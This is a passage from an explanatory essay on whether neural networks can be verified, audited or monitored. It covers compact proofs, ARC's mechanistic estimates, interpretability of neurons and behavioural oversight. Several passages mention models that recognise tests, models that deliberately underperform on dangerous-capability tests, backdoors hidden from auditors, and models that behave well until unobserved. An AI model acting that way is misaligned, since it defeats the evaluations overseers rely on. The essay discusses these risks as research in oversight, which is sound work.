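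A verifier also starts without information about why a network behaves as it does, so it may have to split again on any neuron whose state it can't determine from bounds. Someone who knew what the neurons were for might be able to give it a much shorter proof.

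## Does understanding a network make it cheaper to verify?

Imagine 50 copies of the distance network, which computes the difference between two inputs from 0 to 10. Each copy has its own inputs, and a final neuron adds up the 50 results. The copies contain 100 ReLU neurons, two per copy, which allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Interval arithmetic doesn't check each combination, but it limits each neuron's output only to 10, so it can prove only that the total is at most 1,000. Someone who knows that the two neurons in a copy are never both on can prove, in 50 identical steps, that the total is at most 500.

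Here, understanding the network gives a short proof and a tight bound. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from weights and activations what algorithm a network has learned. If it succeeds on a trained network, the explanation might shorten the proof in the same way.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers. They trained each one from a different random starting point to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible four-number sequences.

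The networks all seem to work in much the same way. A transformer's attention step divides a fixed total of attention among the numbers in the sequence. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. For the sequence 7, 10, 11, 12, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6%, and the 7 gets almost nothing. The network then scores each number roughly according to its share, so 12 gets the highest score.

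Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences is at least some number *b*. Each of their proofs consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs and its tightness by dividing *b* by the true accuracy.

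The argument has to hold for any weights a network of this design could have, so a mistaken idea about how the network works can make the bound low but not false. An auditor has to read the program and the argument but doesn't have to believe the interpretation behind them.

### What a shorter proof costs

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The longest runs the network on every sequence, which gives its exact accuracy. They used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which testing every sequence was feasible.

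A much shorter strategy relies on how attention mixes numbers. Take the sequence 20, 63, 10, 5. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the 5 has a special role. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on this sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that end in 5, have 63 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number from the original. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

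The other 100 strategies save more work by taking the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when a number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The sum is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0. One of Gross and colleagues' tricks is to move the predictable portion of one contribution into the other before taking the worst case, which gives the correct total of 10 in this example.

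These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks, with the operations rounded to a power of two:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Take separate worst cases, with the trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Take separate worst cases, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
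| Also approximate the path that bypasses attention, bounding the error carefully | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, bounding the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

From the first row to the second, the proof becomes about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Shortening it further loses far more accuracy.

The shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained. The bounds also depended on how well the interpretation fitted the network. Several strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it, and they gave higher bounds for networks where this was closer to true. But the relationship was loose, accounting for at most 41% of the variation.

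*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Grading explanations seems a more realistic use for them than certifying large networks. These transformers have a single layer of attention and no ReLU neurons, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

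### Errors that add up only in the worst case

Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent, the total error will usually be around 0.1. A proof can't assume independence, so it has to allow for a total error as large as 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proofs further. The attention step multiplies several matrices (tables of weights), and they replaced each matrix with a simple approximation. Each approximation was good, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became useless. The only way they knew to rule out the worst case was to multiply the full matrices, which is the work they were trying to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short, intelligible reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the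 problem will get worse in networks with more layers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this research, has concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to that of proving how often 0 appears in the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be 0, because they know of no reason for 0 to be more or less common than any other digit. But nobody has proved it, because it is very hard to prove that there is no pattern.

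ARC wants to reason about networks the way mathematicians reason informally about π. It assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and then revises its estimate. ARC now calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong. But when ARC made one for the transformers that pick the largest number, it came much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

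### Counting surprise

In place of proofs, ARC uses surprise accounting to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The method adds two amounts, both measured in bits: how many things in the explanation just happened to be true, and how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a correct guess about a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit.

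ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

- With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to note. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total is 107.
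- The circuit has two halves. Wherever one has an AND gate the other has an OR, and the NOT gates are arranged so that the halves always give opposite results. Noting all this takes another 22 bits. The OR of a statement and its opposite is always true, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23.

ARC built the circuit with only this pattern, so there is probably no better explanation. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that training applied to reach these weights. If the two match, ARC considers the network fully understood.

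### Competing with random sampling

ARC also uses a more practical test, which is whether a mechanistic estimate is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Sampling works badly for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing a network's structure might help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one case. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million samples in total.

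ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimate can always at least match sampling. For each network design, there should be a fixed procedure G. For each set of weights *θ*, there should also be an explanation *π*, at most a constant factor larger than *θ*, such that

average of (G(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − *μ*(*c*))² ≤ *ε*² × average of *σ*²(*c*)

Here *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network, such as its average output when part of the input is fixed. *μ*(*c*) is the true answer and *σ*²(*c*) is the variance of the output. The averages are over all the questions, because if there were only one, the explanation could contain the answer. The right-hand side is the error expected from 1/*ε*² random samples, and G may take about as long as running the network that many times.

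G must also be mechanistic, meaning it derives its estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

A procedure that only matches the accuracy of sampling could still miss rare failures. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a single secret input out of 2¹⁰⁰ and 0 for all the others. The true average and the variance are both about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of about 2⁻²⁰⁰, which satisfies the inequality for any feasible number of samples. ARC hopes that a procedure that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling when the network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do, but the conjecture doesn't imply this.

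### Ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks, each with 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The simplest case has only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the task is to find the position of the smaller one. The network for this has ten weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 times.

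The network has two neurons and reads one number at a time. When it reads *x*₁, each neuron also receives both neurons' activations from the previous step. At the end, the network computes a score for each position. *D* is the score for *x*₁ minus the score for *x*₀. If *D* is positive, the network's answer is that *x*₁ is smaller.

ARC first rescaled the neurons, without changing what the network does, so that one receives each number with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. It then looked at the signs of the weights, and at whether the four weights that carry activations from one step to the next were larger or smaller than 1. Here is an invented example with the same pattern. If *x*₀ is positive, the activations after the network has read both numbers are

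- first neuron: ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₀)
- second neuron: ReLU(1.2*x*₀ − *x*₁)

and *D* is the second activation minus twice the first. This gives three regions, each with its own linear formula:

| Region | Neurons that are on | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ is below 0.9*x*₀ | Second | 1.2*x*₀ − *x*₁ |
| *x*₁ is between 0.9*x*₀ and 1.2*x*₀ | Both | 3*x*₀ − 3*x*₁ |
| *x*₁ is above 1.2*x*₀ | First | 1.8*x*₀ − 2*x*₁ |

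*D* is always positive in the top row, where *x*₁ is smaller, and always negative in the bottom row, where *x*₁ is larger. Both results are correct, and small changes to the weights wouldn't affect them. All the close calls are in the middle row, where the network is right only because the two coefficients are equal. If training had produced 1.21 instead of 1.2, *D* would be 3.01*x*₀ − 3*x*₁, and the network would give the wrong answer whenever *x*₁ was larger than *x*₀ by less than a third of a percent.

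When *x*₀ is negative, there are three more regions, and again only the middle one can contain errors. In ARC's real network, the two coefficients in each middle region agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The error rate follows from geometry. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the errors lie in two thin wedges along the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, one on each side of the origin. A mismatch of 1/2,048 tilts the network's boundary away from this line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges cover about 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws both numbers from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

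The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. In surprise accounting, it comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four weights between steps
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe regions
- 22 bits for the two close matches in the middle regions

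ARC considers this a full understanding, because training probably had to balance those coefficients to get such a low error rate. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), as in the distance network.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even at this size, going through every region would have taken too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries between the regions to reduce the work. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network. ARC also built by hand an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

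The network for ten numbers has 16 neurons and 432 weights, about a tenth as many weights as microgpt, and is 95.3% accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for neurons whose function it could recognise. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one. Another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others help compute the largest number that remains when one position is left out. This is useful because the maximum changes only if the omitted position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

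ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it could not explain the trained one. It had found roles for five neurons, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that are hard to untangle. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its handmade network, and it had no way to handle the errors in its approximations. Its partial account of the trained network was plausible, but ARC could not use it to calculate the 95.3% from the weights.

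ARC invited other researchers to try. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had come back to run the organisation, wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter on the post claimed to have calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights and matched the sampled value of 0.953019. The commenter's code is private, so the claim is hard to assess. A match on one network also doesn't meet ARC's challenge, which tests a method's average error across many altered versions of the network and accounts for the computation it uses.

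### Networks that nobody has trained

ARC has made clearer progress on networks with random weights. Finding a network's average output may not require running it. For example, if the sum entering a single ReLU neuron follows the standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

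In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.) They track the average and variance of the activations in each layer, how pairs of neurons vary together, and similar statistics for larger groups. They use each layer's statistics to calculate those of the next, until they reach the output.

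In networks with 256 neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues' best methods had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for networks of any fixed depth with certain simple activation functions, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough.

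The results are particularly encouraging for rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 570,000. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%.

However, the method's guarantees require random weights, so the training that makes a network useful also undermines the method. Wu and colleagues think that handling trained networks will probably require access to their training history.

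In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve these estimates for random networks. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to do the same for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard". The June round raised the depth from 8 layers to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). One participant reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling (skye_nygaard, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026). But this entry runs each network on a fixed set of well-spread inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. It is good evidence that random sampling is easy to improve on, but not that understanding the network is the way to do it.

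### What an auditor could read

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanation of a large network. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC writes that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Only the procedure G would use it. People would write G once for each network design, so G might be short enough to audit.

This resembles a small proof checker reading a 200-terabyte proof, except that the checker rejects the proof if any step is wrong, whereas ARC doesn't require G to recognise a false explanation. Suppose training tried many random sets of weights and kept one with an unusually high average output. A program that watched the training could record the high average in the explanation but would have no short way to prove it, so G would have to accept it without proof. G could check such claims if it had more time, but ARC estimates that the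 time would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which for Kimi K3 would be a factor of 2.8 trillion.

A false explanation could therefore make G's estimate wrong in either direction, whereas in Gross and colleagues' proofs a bad interpretation only lowers the bound. If a developer removed the part of an explanation that described a backdoor, G might return too low a probability of harm. The trusted base would have to include the program that generated the explanation and the training records it used. An auditor could read that program if it was simple enough, but would still need assurance that the developer had run it honestly. An auditor with only the finished weights might be unable to produce an explanation at all.

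ARC has a reasonable answer to part of this. It wants to prove that the program that writes explanations leads to accurate estimates on average over the randomness in training. With such a proof, nobody would need to check each explanation separately. So far, ARC has no such proof for fully trained networks.

### Objections to ARC's plan

The most obvious objection is that the plan is too ambitious, and Christiano partly agrees. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He still thinks the plan is worth trying because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He also says there is a good chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC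 will find out within 6 to 12 months.

A commenter compared the plan to betting that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the two aren't really related. The conjecture supports his reply, since it only requires an average error comparable to sampling's. In the secret input example, G may answer 0 without finding the input, whereas a fast method for NP-complete problems would have to find it.

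Another difficulty is that networks learn facts about the world that can't be explained by their weights alone. A language model may learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but the reason is in American history. An explanation has to assume some facts like this, but it would be useless for safety if it also assumed that the model behaves well whenever people test it. ARC plans to start with behaviour that depends only on computation and add facts about the world later. This postpones the problem, but it seems sensible to find out first whether the easier case is possible.

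Other commenters doubted that analyzing a network could ever settle whether it does what people want, because that also depends on the people and the situation. Christiano replied that ARC is currently working on precisely defined quantities, and that his ideas for the rest are "far from a complete story".

Even complete success would give people only a limited understanding. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess-playing network should let people predict how often it would win from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the network sometimes chose not to play well, the predicted chance of winning would fall, but the output wouldn't identify this choice as the reason. People also couldn't learn the rules of chess by reading the explanation.

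## Can people understand a large network well enough to audit it?

To audit a network directly, people have to understand it themselves. The strictest standard for this is simulatability. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton used the term in 2016 for models where a person, given the input and the weights, can do every calculation needed to reach the output in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adds that the person should be able to inspect the entire model at once.

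The two-neuron distance network is easy to simulate by hand. Microgpt is a borderline case, because each letter takes about 3,500 multiplications. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would spend nearly ten hours on one letter, and would then know which letter scored highest but not why. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights at a time, so even at one multiplication a second, a person would need about 1,550 years to compute a single piece of text.

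### Summaries that stay true

People understand large systems by relying on summaries of their parts. A programmer who uses a sorting function relies on the summary "returns the same items in order" without reading the code inside. Other programmers then rely on summaries of what the first one wrote, so a small team can understand a program that none of them has read in full.

This works only if each summary is true in every context. If the sorting function sometimes failed when the printer was busy, the programmer would have to know about the printer too. Engineers design software to avoid such surprises, and for seL4 they proved that the summary always holds. Neural networks are not trained to have parts that can be summarized this reliably.

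The third neuron in the faulty distance network is active on every input that breaks the specification, but it stays at zero for 199 pairs out of 200. Someone who watched it for a while might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave a more elaborate demonstration in 2017 with a simulated 6502, the processor in the warhead inspection device. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, even though those transistors belonged to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers. An investigator might have concluded from these results that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". The chip does have reliable summaries, because people designed it around them, but this experiment would not have revealed them.

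### People with a transparent model

An auditor also has to use the information a model provides. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments on 3,800 people. Their model estimated New York apartment prices with a weighted sum, about as simple as a learned model can be. It used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

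In the first experiment, about 1,000 people practised with the model on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high. For example, a model that adds $300,000 for each bathroom would add $900,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, although few buyers would pay much for the third.

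People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely when it was right, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct its two large mistakes. The result was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the unusual apartments. In their third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who had seen the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

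The participants were members of the public, paid $2.50 each in the first experiment. A professional auditor would look harder but would rarely have a model this simple. The note worked because the researchers already knew which apartments would fool the model, which is what an auditor is trying to find out. Making an estimate before looking at the model seems more useful because it doesn't require that knowledge.

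Researchers now often use "simulatability" in a less demanding sense, to mean whether someone can predict a model's output from an explanation of it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models predict a model's behavior before and after they see its explanation of itself. Because human studies are hard to scale, many researchers use only language models as judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these judges can predict the output without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped.

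A test in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also used language models as judges. They had to predict which of four size ranges a model's output fell into. They were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 39% of the time with a written explanation, figures on each input's influence and performance statistics, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.9. A judge that always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, so none of the explanations was much use for this task. An auditor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is worse than no auditor, though this test doesn't show that people respond the same way.

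### Neurons with several meanings

To audit a large network, people first need to find parts they can summarize reliably. The neuron is the natural candidate. If one neuron responded only to dogs and another only to cars, people could label them one by one.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example, a neuron in Google's 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), neurons like this were the main obstacle to the first attempts to reverse-engineer the network.

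The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. "Dog" might be activations of 0.5 and 0, and "apple" 1 and 0.5, so neither neuron means anything by itself.

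However, concepts can interfere with each other. If "heart" were 0.5 and 0.5, an input containing both a dog and a heart would add up to 1 and 0.5, the pattern for "apple". This confusion rarely causes errors if the concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers have observed polysemanticity, and superposition is a theory of why it happens. If the theory is right, an auditor can't summarise neurons one at a time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found both single-meaning neurons and superposition in real language models, and notes that superposition undermines attempts to divide a network into separately meaningful parts. Nguyen, McLean and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

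Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts. This gave auditors another learned system to check, and the results were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams identified different features in the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" could respond to almost any awe-inspiring text.

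### The V-shaped neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes.

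Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it, which supports his view, because a detector for cats and other animals might well have responded to a dog. Cammarata says he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the network for thousands of hours.

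In language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron takes on cases related to the ones it already handles. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them. He concludes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

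Explaining a neuron by what the inputs it responds to have in common is risky, because a determined person can find a link between almost any collection of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the link is Italy, which produces all of them. But Italy also produces shoes, cheese and helicopters, so if the neuron doesn't respond to those, the label is wrong. The fair test is to write the label down and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs.

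Cammarata has qualified his best-known example. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects every V shape. Someone who knows only the shared feature can see why the neuron responds to both cats and cars, but can't be sure how it will respond to other V shapes.

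### What the counts measure

Cammarata supports his argument with new counts for two language models, GPT-2 XL (the largest version of GPT-2) and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The 2023 count comes from a project he started at OpenAI.

| Model and year | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captured over half the variance in the neuron's activation | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
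| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The neuron "pole" had one main job, often with small offshoots | About 90% of poles |

In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says he found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

thezvi warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares two different measures. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and an explanation passed only if it could be used to predict much of the rise and fall of the neuron's activation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 passed. A neuron with one clear meaning could still fail, because "responds to V shapes" isn't enough to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a particular V.

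The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because it at least uses the same model. With 500 neurons chosen at random, chance would shift the 70% by only about four points either way. The larger uncertainty is what counts as "one main meaning". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports.

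Counting poles also makes the result look better. A neuron in this kind of model can have a positive or a negative activation, and each sign is one pole. A neuron that responds to legal language at one pole and to fruit at the other counts as two clean poles, although many people would call it polysemantic.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the language-model audit as preliminary. Head Topics notes that the percentages depend on where he set his thresholds. He has promised a technical companion paper describing the experiments in detail. Until other people can apply his criteria to the same neurons and compare their labels, the counts are best treated as an experienced researcher's estimate.

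Separate evidence gives some support for studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's computation takes no more neurons than it takes features extracted by a second network. This suggests that the second network may be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a meaning a person would recognise.

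### Labelling, predicting and excluding

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, an auditor with a label for each one would not yet know what the network does.

In the distance network, accurate labels for the two neurons would be "how far *a* exceeds *b*" and "how far *b* exceeds *a*". The last neuron adds their activations, which gives the distance. If it subtracted the second from the first instead, both labels would still be accurate, but the network would output *a* − *b*, which is negative whenever *b* is larger.

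To predict behaviour, people therefore have to understand how neurons work together. Cammarata expects this to become easier as more neurons are labelled, as each answer in a crossword limits the others. He also thinks larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. Both ideas are plausible, and Arora and colleagues have developed a way to trace how neurons influence one another. But ARC found roles for several neurons in AlgZoo's 432-weight network and still couldn't calculate the network's accuracy from those roles.

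Concepts may also be spread across neurons in ways that people would miss if they labeled neurons one at a time. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how models use many activations at once to arrange the days of the week in a loop. A person could label every neuron involved without noticing the loop.

A network can represent something correctly and still fail to act on it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which information about hazards was detectable inside a model far more often than the model's output reflected it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. An auditor who examined only the internals would have expected the model to be much safer than it was.

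Showing that a network has no dangerous mechanism is even harder, because it requires a claim about everything in the network and every situation it might be used in. A neuron for pointed objects and a representation of socks would not look suspicious from their labels, but Nanda's example in Hindustan Times is that the neuron could be part of a plan to take over the world when the two fire together.

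Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind Cammarata studies, which makes roughly 1.3 trillion pairs. Checking them all at one pair a second would take more than 40,000 years, and a mechanism could easily involve more than two neurons. Any AI systems used to do this instead of people would need checking too.

Between 2% and 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, or about 65,000 to 130,000, are unexplained. A proof would have to allow for the worst possible behavior from all of them, so any guarantee about the model would probably be useless.

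Cammarata's evidence bears mainly on labelling. It gives some reason to hope for better predictions, but falls far short of ruling out any behaviour. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that making a model more legible does not show that people can identify or prevent any dangerous behaviour. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubted in October 2024, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks.

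Labels are still useful for finding problems. One neuron that reliably contributes to deception would be worth knowing about even if a million others remained unexplained. Nanda seems to have settled on a similar goal. Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, explains that Nanda no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely. Identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if people use other techniques to fill the gaps.

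### The case for checking behaviour instead

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals is valuable, but argue that it should not decide whether people may use the model. They argue that an opaque system can be acceptable for a narrow use if people can check its outputs independently, and that even a fully transparent system can be unacceptable if nobody monitors it or answers for the harm it does.

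Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI with surgeons. When a hospital lets a surgeon operate, it relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability for malpractice and a procedure for withdrawing her licence. It doesn't need a theory of how her brain works. She is also permitted to do only particular kinds of work, and they want permission for AI to be just as specific, because a model can be good at one task and bad at the next. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem beyond the model's abilities.

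They propose six requirements for each use of a model:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone can check independently
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

Each requirement scores 1 if the evidence for it is adequate and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A model with excellent test results but no appeal procedure therefore scores 0. A one-line program could apply this rule, but people would have to decide each score. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that existing practice falls well short of these requirements. In one review, only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

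The comparison with surgeons is persuasive where mistakes are fairly common and people can count them. It is less convincing for a model that can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues report that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Konrad and colleagues also cite research in which language models deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers had prompted or trained them to do so.

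They propose using several kinds of independent evaluator and monitoring the model after release. This should catch a model that gradually gets worse at reading scans, because the errors will appear in the statistics while there is still time to withdraw it. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until nobody is testing it, especially if its first serious failure does irreversible harm.

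## Can simple measurements of a network's internals serve as a monitor?

If a model behaves well only during testing, people have to catch its bad behavior in use. One approach is to measure something inside the network on every input and raise an alarm when the measurement looks wrong. This requires less understanding than a full audit, because nobody has to label every neuron. Some of the measuring tools are fixed formulas, and others are language models trained to describe activations. Tools that involve more training usually reveal more but are harder to audit.

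### Hashes and norms

A cryptographic hash involves no training. A program such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit number from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The program is short enough for one person to read. An inspector who has the hash of the weights that a laboratory tested can confirm that a company has the same file, but also needs assurance that the company's machines load that file.

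Even the faulty distance network has a valid hash, so a match shows only that the weights are unchanged.

Norms and singular values give more information about the weights. The norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. In the original distance network, the first two neurons have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives singular values of 2 and 0. The 0 corresponds to both inputs rising by the same amount, which doesn't change the distance between them. Adding the third neuron raises the 0 to 1.4. Someone comparing the two versions could tell that the network had begun to respond to the sum of its inputs, but not whether this was a fault.

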